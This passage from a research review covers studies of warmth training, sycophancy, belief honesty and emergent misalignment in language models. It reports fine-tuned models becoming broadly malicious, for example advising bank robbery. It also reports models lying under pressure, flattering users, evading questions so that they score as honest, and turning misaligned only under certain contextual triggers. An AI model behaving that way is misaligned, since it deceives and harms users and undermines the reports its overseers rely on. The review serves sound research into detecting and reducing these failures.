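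Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues did. They went through 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,617 twice, so Shi and colleagues' models saw about five times as many examples. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also twice the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Heavier training gives a model more opportunity to lose earlier abilities. For GPT-4o, the cold training used a lower learning rate than the warm training because the model became unstable at the higher rate.

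Model size may matter too. The cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, while all of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models had about 8 billion. The smaller Llama was the only model that both studies fine-tuned, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. It was also the only model whose general knowledge declined with warm training.

The two studies gave tests of the same name in different formats. Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer the factual questions freely, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA. On GSM8K, the unaltered small Llama scored 77% in one study and 39% in the other, where the prompt asked for a bare number. A model fine-tuned on chatty conversations might score lower because it handles such formats badly, even if it could otherwise answer correctly. Multiple-choice tests might also miss errors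 that appear only when a warm model answers freely, as MMLU did for four of Ibrahim and colleagues' five models.

The reply makes it doubtful that warmth alone accounts for the full 7.4 points, especially in small models. Warmth may still have some effect, given the drops under the friendly system prompt. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require training the same models equally hard on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then letting them answer freely.

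### Belief honesty and resistance to sycophancy

Accuracy is only one part of factual honesty. A model that gets more plain questions wrong after warmth training may be just as honest about what it believes as before. The MASK benchmark measures this kind of honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its own neutral answers.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%.

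The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie. Evasions don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would count as lying 0% of the time, as Ren and colleagues confirm in a comment on the benchmark. A model's score can rise because it tells the truth more often or because it evades more questions.

Shi and colleagues used 125 MASK items, which appear to be requests for disinformation. In one, the user asks for a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landing was a hoax. They measured sycophancy separately, with 900 questions on politics, philosophy and language research in which the user first described their views. Resistance is the share of questions on which the model chose an answer other than the user's.

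| Training | Qwen3: honesty | Qwen3: resistance | Llama: honesty | Llama: resistance | DeepSeek: honesty | DeepSeek: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 6.4 | 50 | 3.7 | 68 | 4.3 |
| ShareGPT, original replies | 63 | 4.1 | 34 | 4.2 | 42 | 2.1 |
| ShareGPT, warm | 65 | 4.4 | 42 | 3.6 | 57 | 3.0 |
| ShareGPT, matched tone | 68 | 4.3 | 70 | 5.3 | 72 | 3.9 |
| Test-like data, warm | 22 | 6.4 | 27 | 3.7 | 55 | 5.6 |
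| Test-like data, matched tone | 51 | 7.9 | 42 | 9.6 | 62 | 5.6 |

(All figures are percentages. "Honesty" is belief honesty.)

Belief honesty and resistance to sycophancy often moved in opposite directions after training, whereas a single honesty trait should raise or lower both together. ShareGPT training roughly doubled Qwen3's belief honesty, from 31% to between 63% and 68%, but its resistance to sycophancy fell from 6.4% to about 4%. After Llama was trained on the test-like data with matched tone, its resistance rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, while its belief honesty fell from 50% to 42%. The results for the 15 trained versions in the table are about what one would expect if the two measures were unrelated: eight moved in opposite directions on them, five moved in the same direction, and two showed no change in resistance.

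The evidence that the two scores moved in opposite directions is weaker than it looks. Qwen3's belief honesty rose greatly, from about 39 of the 125 items to at least 79, but its resistance fell only from about 58 of the 900 questions to between 37 and 40. A drop of that size would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in 20. Llama's resistance clearly rose, from about 33 questions to 86, but the fall in its belief honesty, from about 63 items to 53, could easily be chance. For each model, then, there is good evidence that one score improved greatly and the other did not improve with it, but only weak evidence that the other got worse.

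Resistance was also very low throughout. Even at 9.6%, Llama took the user's side on more than 90% of the questions. A model that ignored the user and picked at random between two answers would score 50%, so a small rise could mean that a model had become more erratic rather than more independent. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the test measures how often a model follows the user's opinion and does not cover disputed facts or feedback on a user's work.

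Tone did affect belief honesty. In all six comparisons, the model trained with matched tone was more honest than the model trained on the same data with warm replies, by 3 to 29 points. The matched-tone model was also more resistant in four of the six. Uniform warmth may therefore do more damage when a model is under pressure than when it answers a plain question.

The two scores can also rise together. Across the eight system prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, belief honesty and resistance correlated at 0.83 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.93 in Llama. Both were highest under the accuracy-first prompt, which told the model to correct wrong beliefs and refuse harmful requests without softening. But a broad instruction like this can change both scores at once, regardless of how training on one would affect the other.

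Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that some gains in belief honesty come from evasion. They added emotional statements, such as a plea for help, to several kinds of request. When the statement came after the request, the untrained Llama's belief honesty rose from 36% to 60%, but its accuracy on medical reasoning questions fell from 43% to 17%. When the statement came first, neither score changed by more than a percentage point. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes the model more careful, but they also report that it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering the medical question. A model that did the same when asked for the hoax article would tell no lie and so score as honest, as would one that responded to the tea seller's worries with sympathy and never mentioned the plan.

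## How training on false answers spreads to other behaviour

In the warmth experiments, researchers tried to change the tone of the training replies without changing the facts. Other researchers have trained models on wrong answers about one subject and then tested how the models behaved on other subjects. If learning false answers in mathematics also made a model flatter people, honesty about facts and honesty about a user's ideas would have something in common, and training on honest answers might make a model franker about those ideas.

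### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. Misaligned here means malicious or harmful, such as advice to use violence to get money. Betley and colleagues called this spread emergent misalignment.

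*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One model learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned to write insecure code for users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control suggests that training on insecure code was not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues reasoned that a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but would not give it to a user who was unaware of the flaws.

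When Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control with GPT-4.1, 7.1% of answers were still misaligned if the question came with a note about preparing class materials, as in the training data. GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

The misaligned models in the original experiment, which were trained on code with hidden flaws, also became less truthful about facts. They scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, lower than the unmodified GPT-4o, though nothing in their training concerned the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers.

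### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) offers an explanation similar to Marks and colleagues' idea that training moves a model among characters. The team first showed that the effect didn't depend on code. They wrote wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one subject at a time. The model became broadly misaligned whichever subject it was trained on. After training on bad advice about cars, it told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank.

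To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and steered GPT-4o along each one. Of the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment, the most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

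Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training replies more likely. Suppose a model starts out 99% like an honest adviser and 1% like a liar. The honest adviser gives a confidently false answer 1% of the time, and the liar 90% of the time. After one such answer, the odds of the liar are

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.91

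which is a probability of about 48%. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and the numbers are invented, but they show how a few false answers could strengthen a character that was previously very unlikely. The liar's other habits would then come along too.

A reinforcement learning experiment gives some support to this account. The team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers without showing it any examples of them. The model still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy" persona. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the model had probably learned this persona before this training.

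In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

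A model that moved towards these villainous characters wouldn't necessarily flatter the user, though. None of the ten features in GPT-4o concerns flattery, and one responds to scathing reviews, so the model might harshly criticise the tea plan instead of praising it. Malice and falsehood are also partly separate in these features. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

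Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. But a model that does well on ordinary questions can still be misaligned on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good chat replies. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

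### Five grades of wrong answer

Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people, so these experiments don't show whether falsehood alone would have the same effect. *Knowingly Wrong* tests this with false but harmless answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly, then had it rewrite its answers three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. In one trivia example, a slightly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most wrong answer has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

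The researchers fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on each grade separately, leaving out the instruction to be wrong. For comparison, they trained other copies on correct answers. They then asked questions unrelated to the training, including the kind Betley and colleagues used. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The correlation between the model's initial disbelief in the training answers and its later misalignment was above 0.8 in all four subjects on Betley and colleagues' questions, and above 0.7 on a second set. The model's general knowledge stayed mostly intact.

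After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still preferred the true answer when choosing from a list. A probe for truth gave a less clear result, because the trained kind of wrong answer had become harder to distinguish from a true one. The researchers call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and found that both it and misalignment increased as the training answers became more wrong.

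They also measured how far the model had moved along eight persona vectors. It moved most along those for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and it moved further when the training answers were more wrong. It moved less along the other five, which included sycophancy.

False answers that a model disbelieves more strongly can also be more absurd. The claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, suits a joker or a troll, and a model that learned to play such a character might give misaligned answers for that reason, whatever it believed. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than subtly wrong advice did. Yet subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones in their experiments, the reverse of the pattern in *Knowingly Wrong*. One reason may be that Wang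 and colleagues set absurd answers aside as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. The advice used in training was also often harmful, whether its errors were subtle or obvious.

The figure of 60% does not hold for all training on false mathematics either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on another set of wrong mathematical answers. The misaligned share of the models' replies to eight of Betley and colleagues' questions averaged 0.00. They used different models and data, and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so their models may have changed less. The training did, however, make the models more deceptive.

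### One false fact, taught in two ways

A second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* comes closer to separating falsehood from disbelief. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and wrote a false version of each. They produced training replies for each false version in two ways. In the "instructed" version, they told a model to base its answers on the false claim that Remain had won, and never to admit that it was false. In the "immersive" version, they described a world in which Remain had won, with all the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

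Both kinds of training made the model state the false fact. To find out whether it still believed the true one, the researchers used a probe for truth:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A large positive number means the model still represents the truth, and a negative number means the false version has replaced it. For instructed facts, surviving belief correlated at 0.96 with the share of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' questions, and at 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 figure appears to leave out a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the surviving belief would predict.

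The immersive version caused less misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers propose that a coherent story lets the model come to believe what it says, whereas the instructed version trains it to assert something it still considers false. On this account, the harm comes from a failure of belief honesty. Inaccuracy doesn't explain the difference, since both models are equally wrong about the referendum.

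The researchers also ran the training replies for seven of the facts through the original model and compared the two versions on the eight persona vectors. Only sycophancy was reliably higher in the instructed version for every fact. Saying something false because someone else wants it said resembles giving in to a user, but the instructions for writing those replies demanded a compliant, unqualified style. The researchers warn that the difference may reflect that style rather than anything that causes misalignment.

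Their explanation is plausible, but something about the story besides belief must also matter, because the immersive version still caused less misalignment at the same level of surviving belief. With only 12 facts, a few unusual ones could also change the correlation considerably. It is also hard to establish that a trained model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they state. Such a model may have come to believe what it states, or learned a particular reply as a reflex, with no conflicting belief. *Knowingly Wrong* at least measures belief, though its two measures disagree in the graded experiment.

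### Dishonesty and sycophancy after narrow training

Most studies of emergent misalignment measure malice, but Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty and sycophancy in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned small models on code, mathematics or medical advice that was correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong. One of their tests has 43 sycophancy questions, which the model reasons about before answering. It fails if its final reply contradicts the belief shown in its reasoning.

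| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 14.2 | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |

(Percentage of sycophantic replies. The figures after training are averages over code, mathematics and medicine.)

In Llama, severely wrong answers doubled the sycophancy rate, while correct ones left it unchanged. This is good evidence that training on false answers can spread to deference. In Qwen, severely wrong answers left the rate about where it had started. It was higher than after correct answers only because the correct answers had lowered it. That fall would be encouraging if it were reliable, but it amounts to about four questions out of 43. In a second run, untrained Qwen was already down to three sycophantic replies. (The paper prints that result as 69.76%, but the total in the same row implies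 6.98%.)

Hu and colleagues also measured belief honesty with parts of the MASK benchmark. In one example, a model told customers that a product was healthy, although it believed the product contained harmful substances. On questions that supplied the relevant facts, Llama's honesty score was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics and 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics. The gap was larger for finance (49.3% after correct answers and 15.0% after false ones) and law (52.6% and 11.7%). Both Llama and Qwen2.5 also became less likely to admit ignorance when a question had no answer.

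But on the part of the benchmark where prompts asked for disinformation, the honesty score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 28% to 100% after training on severely wrong medical advice. The score may have risen because the training made the model evasive or confused, which MASK does not count as lying. It seems unlikely that the training made the model perfectly honest.

Domingues and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They trained their eight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They report each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

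shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of cases before training and 65% after, the shift would be 0.15 / 0.50, or 0.3. The table gives each model's average shift across the datasets.

| Model | Hallucination | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
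| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Sycophancy rose by 0.14 on average, much less than hallucination (0.27) or deception (0.43). Models whose hallucination rose more also tended to become more sycophantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But much of that correlation comes from two models at the extremes, because fine-tuning changed Ministral greatly and Qwen3.8 hardly at all, whatever the behaviour. Among the five models in between, from Llama to Gemma 3 12B, the correlation is only 0.3. Gemma 3 4B became clearly more prone to hallucinate and deceive but no more sycophantic, which we would not expect if a single honesty trait were behind all three behaviours. Some of the increase in hallucination could also come from lost knowledge, since Ministral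 and Gemma 3 4B lost six or seven percentage points on tests of general ability.

Of the 13 datasets, one contained hallucinated replies and another contained sycophantic ones. Training on them worsened the other behaviours by an average of 0.31 and 0.33 respectively, so the effects of both kinds of bad example can spread widely. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning on two sycophancy datasets raised measures of misalignment, deception and false belief by less than five percentage points. Judging by their names, those datasets concerned opinions on politics and language research, whereas Domingues and colleagues chose the most overt examples available. A model that echoes a political opinion may not be asserting anything it disbelieves, so under the mechanism in *Knowingly Wrong*, the effect should be small.

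### Whether honesty could spread in the same way

If training a model to assert what it doesn't believe makes it dishonest elsewhere, then training it to assert only what it does believe might make it more honest elsewhere. Teaching it more facts might have no such effect, because that changes its beliefs and its statements together. Both predictions are inferences from the mechanism, and the experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* did not test them.

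| The model learns to give | Statement and belief | Predicted effect on honesty elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact that it comes to believe | Match | Little or none |
| A true fact that it still rejects | Conflict | Possibly less honest |
| "I don't know" when it doesn't know | Match | Possibly more honest |
| "I don't know" when it does know | Conflict | Possibly less honest |

On the second row, *Knowingly Wrong* points out that a true update looks just like a false one to a model that believes the opposite. If a model believed the tea market was worth £65 million, training it to say £40 million without changing that belief could do harm, even though £40 million is correct. The last row could matter for abstention training, because in Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, about a third of the answers that the cautious model withheld would have been right.

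The inference is somewhat plausible for disputed facts. Pandey argues that a model detects the user's error and agrees anyway, which is another case of asserting what it doesn't believe. The inference fits feedback less well, because a flattering review can mislead just by leaving things out, or can express a sincere but biased judgment like Sycophantic Suze's.

Bad behaviour may also spread more easily than good. In the earlier calculation, one false answer made the liar much more likely because an honest adviser would almost never give it. Now suppose that a frank adviser and a flatterer both give the right size for the tea market 90% of the time. A correct answer multiplies the odds between them by 0.90 / 0.90, or 1, so even a thousand correct answers would leave the odds unchanged. Admitting ignorance would favour the frank adviser only if frank characters do it more often than flatterers,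 and timid characters may do it most often.

The correct-answer controls in these studies provide little evidence on this, because most of them began with models that gave almost no misaligned answers and so could barely improve. Llama could have improved on Hu and colleagues' sycophancy test, but training on correct answers made no difference. In another of their experiments, training on ordinary instruction data raised Llama's honesty score on questions with supplied facts from 47.8% to 62.8%, but its sycophancy rate rose from 14.0% to 27.9%. The sycophancy increase is only from six questions to 12, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the two kinds of honesty improved together.

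Some evidence suggests that honesty can spread. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers started with models that withhold or distort information on censored topics, and trained them on conversations in which the assistant behaves dishonestly, then admits it when the user asks. The models afterwards answered more truthfully on censored topics, which the training conversations did not target. However, training on an ordinary instruction dataset, included as a control, also produced high honesty scores. The improvement may therefore come less from practice in honesty than from weakening a narrow habit of censorship.

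The quick reversal of emergent misalignment has a similar limitation. Fine-tuning on secure code or good health advice improved GPT-4o's behaviour widely, but only returned it to roughly what it had been before. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data also weakens certain features of the helpful assistant, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. Yet suppressing many of those features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The features that repair a model are therefore not always ones that can break it, so evidence that training can spread dishonesty doesn't establish that training can spread honesty in the same way.

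Honesty might also spread only to situations that resemble the training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model was harmless when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A model trained to admit ignorance on exam questions might likewise be candid on prompts that look like exams but flatter a user who shares a business plan.

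The usual tests would miss this, because they rarely involve judging anyone's work. Betley and colleagues' questions are about topics such as boredom, money and wishes. Domingues and colleagues score sycophancy against a reference answer, so their test is closer to a dispute over a fact than to a request for feedback. They also found that scores on eight of Betley and colleagues' questions explained 77% of the variation in hallucination between fine-tuned models, but only 43% for sycophancy. The rise to 60% in *Knowingly Wrong* is therefore a poor predictor of how readily the model would agree with a user, let alone of how it would review a tea plan.

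Researchers could test the inference directly by training one copy of a model to say "I don't know" only when it doesn't know, and another to say it equally often but at random. Both copies would then review plans whose flaws they had already identified when asked neutrally. If only the first copy became more willing to tell users about those flaws, the likely cause would be that it had learned to match its statements to its beliefs. If both did, the cause would more likely be a general habit of caution.

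## How far training against sycophancy carries over

A developer can train a model directly to be frank with users, rather than relying on honesty about facts to carry over, and then check what else changes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such attempt, which began with a survey of real conversations.

### Training on relationship advice

The researchers sampled a million conversations on claude.ai from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The study therefore covers judgments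 of users' plans and conduct.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.33), and Anthropic chose that topic for training. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

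Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Anthropic offers this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, but the extra pushback can't explain much of it. If the 18% and 9% rates held in every domain, relationship conversations would be sycophantic 10.9% of the time (0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9) and the others 10.4%. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as users telling one-sided stories or pushback having a much stronger effect when the subject is a relationship.

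To train the next models, the researchers looked for the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or large amounts of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution. Grading against written principles removes the need for a reference answer. But the reward then depends on the grader's judgment, and a grader that missed polite evasions would fail to penalize them.

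Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic used a technique called prefilling, which presents the earlier replies to the new model as its own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so prefilling makes a frank answer harder. With the tea plan, the earlier replies might have called the plan brilliant twice, and the new model would now have to bring up the £2 loss.

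On relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole, and Mythos Preview showed the same two improvements. (The overall rate includes relationship conversations, so it may overstate the change in other domains.)

In one example close to a feedback request, a user wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 replied with excessive flattery, while Mythos Preview declined and explained that it had too little information to judge. Declining here resembles abstaining on a factual question. But declining to guess someone's intelligence is easier than telling them their writing is weak, and the example doesn't include Mythos Preview's opinion of the writing.

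Anthropic warns that it had no comparison model trained in the same way but without the new scenarios. Many things change between generations of models, so the scenarios may have caused all of the improvement or very little of it. The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the new models. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. On a test built from the older model's failures, the newer model would look much better even though it was just as sycophantic overall.

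If the scenarios did cause the improvement, its spread beyond relationships is unsurprising. The constitution covers honesty in general, and people probably defend a decision to quit a job much as they defend a decision about a partner. The result is evidence that the improvement can transfer between kinds of personal advice when users apply similar pressure. Those kinds of advice are more alike than exam questions and a business plan.

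### Deference learned from correct answers

Training on one narrow task can make a model more sycophantic on others, as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed in a controlled experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations about greatest common divisors. In one, the user thinks that the largest number dividing both 192 and 160 is 32, and asks if that is correct. The assistant replies, "Excellent work! Your reasoning is impeccable", then works through the steps and confirms the answer. The user was right in every training conversation, but after training the model also agreed with users who were wrong, both on these problems and on other tasks.

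All the mathematical answers in the training data were correct, although the compliment in this example was baseless because the user hadn't shown any reasoning. The data fitted two rules equally well: confirm what is true, and confirm whatever the user says. *Knowingly Wrong* traced the spread of dishonesty to answers that a model disbelieves, but this model learned to defer to users by training on correct answers. In Pandey's training, half of the users were wrong, which ruled out the second rule. That training reduced deference while leaving the shared heads and representation largely intact. Plain questions can't rule out the second rule because the user doesn't propose an answer.

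Wichers and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning to defer by adding an inoculation prompt, "Behave as if the above solution is correct", to the training conversations. This reduced its later agreement with users who were wrong, presumably because the instruction already accounted for the assistant's agreement during training. The method is brittle, since changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

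Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise people less, but most of these instructions left its agreement with wrong users unchanged or increased it. This happened even though the model had learned praise and agreement from the same replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues had separated the two by steering, and this experiment suggests that training can also reduce one without reducing the other. A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore need to deal with its praise separately.

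### Why holding firm differs from being honest

Much of the training against sycophancy uses disputed facts, because a program can check the answers. It teaches the model to keep a correct answer when the user objects, but sometimes the user is right. Suppose a model tells the tea seller that every box loses £2, and the seller replies that the £14 cost includes a £3 deposit on a tin, which the supplier refunds when the customer returns it. If every customer returns the tin, a box costs £11 and earns £1. A frank adviser would withdraw the criticism, perhaps after asking how many tins come back. A model that had learned only to keep its answer would repeat the criticism, and a test that counted every change of mind as sycophancy would reward it.

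Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far new information should move a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the information if the user is right / chance if the user is wrong), where the odds are those in favour of the user's claim

Suppose a model thinks the tea market is nine times as likely to be worth £40 million as £400 million, the user's figure. If users are twice as likely to insist on £400 million when it is correct as when the true figure is £40 million, their insistence raises the odds of £400 million from 1/9 to 2/9, and the model should keep its answer. If a sound survey reports £400 million, and is 50 times as likely to do so when that is the true figure, the odds rise from 1/9 to 50/9, and the model should change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayesian reasoning to separate sycophantic shifts from rational ones. Its measures don't require a known correct answer, so researchers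 could apply them to uncertain or subjective questions.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training for firmness makes models ignore good evidence, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. An honest model should rarely give way to the bare suggestion and should usually accept the note.

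The researchers then trained one copy of each model to keep correct answers under pressure, and another to do that and also accept good evidence. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were as follows.

| Questions | Firmness only: gives way to pressure | Firmness only: accepts evidence | Both: gives way to pressure | Both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
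| Facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical word problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

(Changes from the untrained model, in percentage points.)

Firmness training made Llama give way less on every question set, but on true-or-false claims it also made the model far less willing to accept a sound correction. Across all four models, the training reduced giving way in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of accepting evidence got worse, though some of these declines are trivial, such as a drop of about two questions on TruthfulQA. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3 8B, which had given way least before training and gave way more afterwards.

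Training for both goals largely solved the problem in Llama, which improved on both in three of the four sets. Some conflict between the goals remained in seven of the 16 combinations of model and set. Developers can therefore often reduce the downside of firmness by including training examples in which the user is right, but that doesn't reliably remove it.

Training may also have done less harm than it seems to Llama's ability to weigh evidence. Before the training, Llama abandoned 91% of its correct answers on true-or-false claims when the user merely suggested the opposite, but only 80% of its wrong ones when it received evidence. Many of its corrections may therefore have come from a habit of switching whenever someone challenged it. A model that loses this habit will correct itself less often even if it weighs evidence as well as before. To measure that effect, the researchers would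 also have to challenge wrong answers without offering evidence.

All four models accepted the same note less often when the user presented it as their own opinion than when it appeared as a reference note. Qwen3's acceptance rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%, and Llama's from 60.7% to 53.9%. A model can therefore give too little weight to a user's evidence even if it gives too much to their insistence.

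Ma and colleagues suggest that firmness training has this side effect because giving way and accepting evidence use much of the same machinery. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons were the same for both, depending on the model. The directions for the two also had average cosines between 0.40 and 0.84. But the researchers computed both directions by comparing conversations with and without a follow-up message, so some of the similarity may reflect only the presence of that message.

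Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. When the user suggested a different answer, Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, and Opus 5 rejected some of those too. Counting only how often each model follows the user therefore exaggerates how much more honest Opus 5 is than Sonnet 5.

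Models can also be too firm in emotional conversations, withholding validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) scores this failure separately from sycophancy. It tested two prompts that told models to hold their position under pressure, one in a neutral tone and the other with proportionate warmth. The neutral prompt left sycophancy 5 to 18 points lower than the warm one, but models using it withheld deserved validation in 8% to 42% of cases. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, switching from the warm prompt to the neutral one cut sycophancy by 17.5 points and raised these failures by 40.9 points. The warm prompt reduced sycophancy in all four models without increasing these failures, much as matching tone to task helped Shi and colleagues' models. However, the researchers had tuned the warm prompt by hand on the same guide used to score the models.

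### A reward without a reference answer

Training for firmness usually requires known answers, which feedback requests lack. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a reward that needs none. The model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply includes both an answer and a prediction of how the other replies will answer. An answer earns more when it is more common than the replies predicted:

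score = ln(actual share of replies giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose six of ten replies correct the user and four agree, while the typical prediction was an even split. Each correction then scores ln(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.18, and each agreement scores ln(0.4 / 0.5), or about −0.22. The score also includes a term that rewards accurate predictions. When the model was pressured on true-or-false questions, this training cut the rate at which it changed its answer from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy from 80% to 93%. The training did about as well as two methods that train on correct answers, but used much more computing power.

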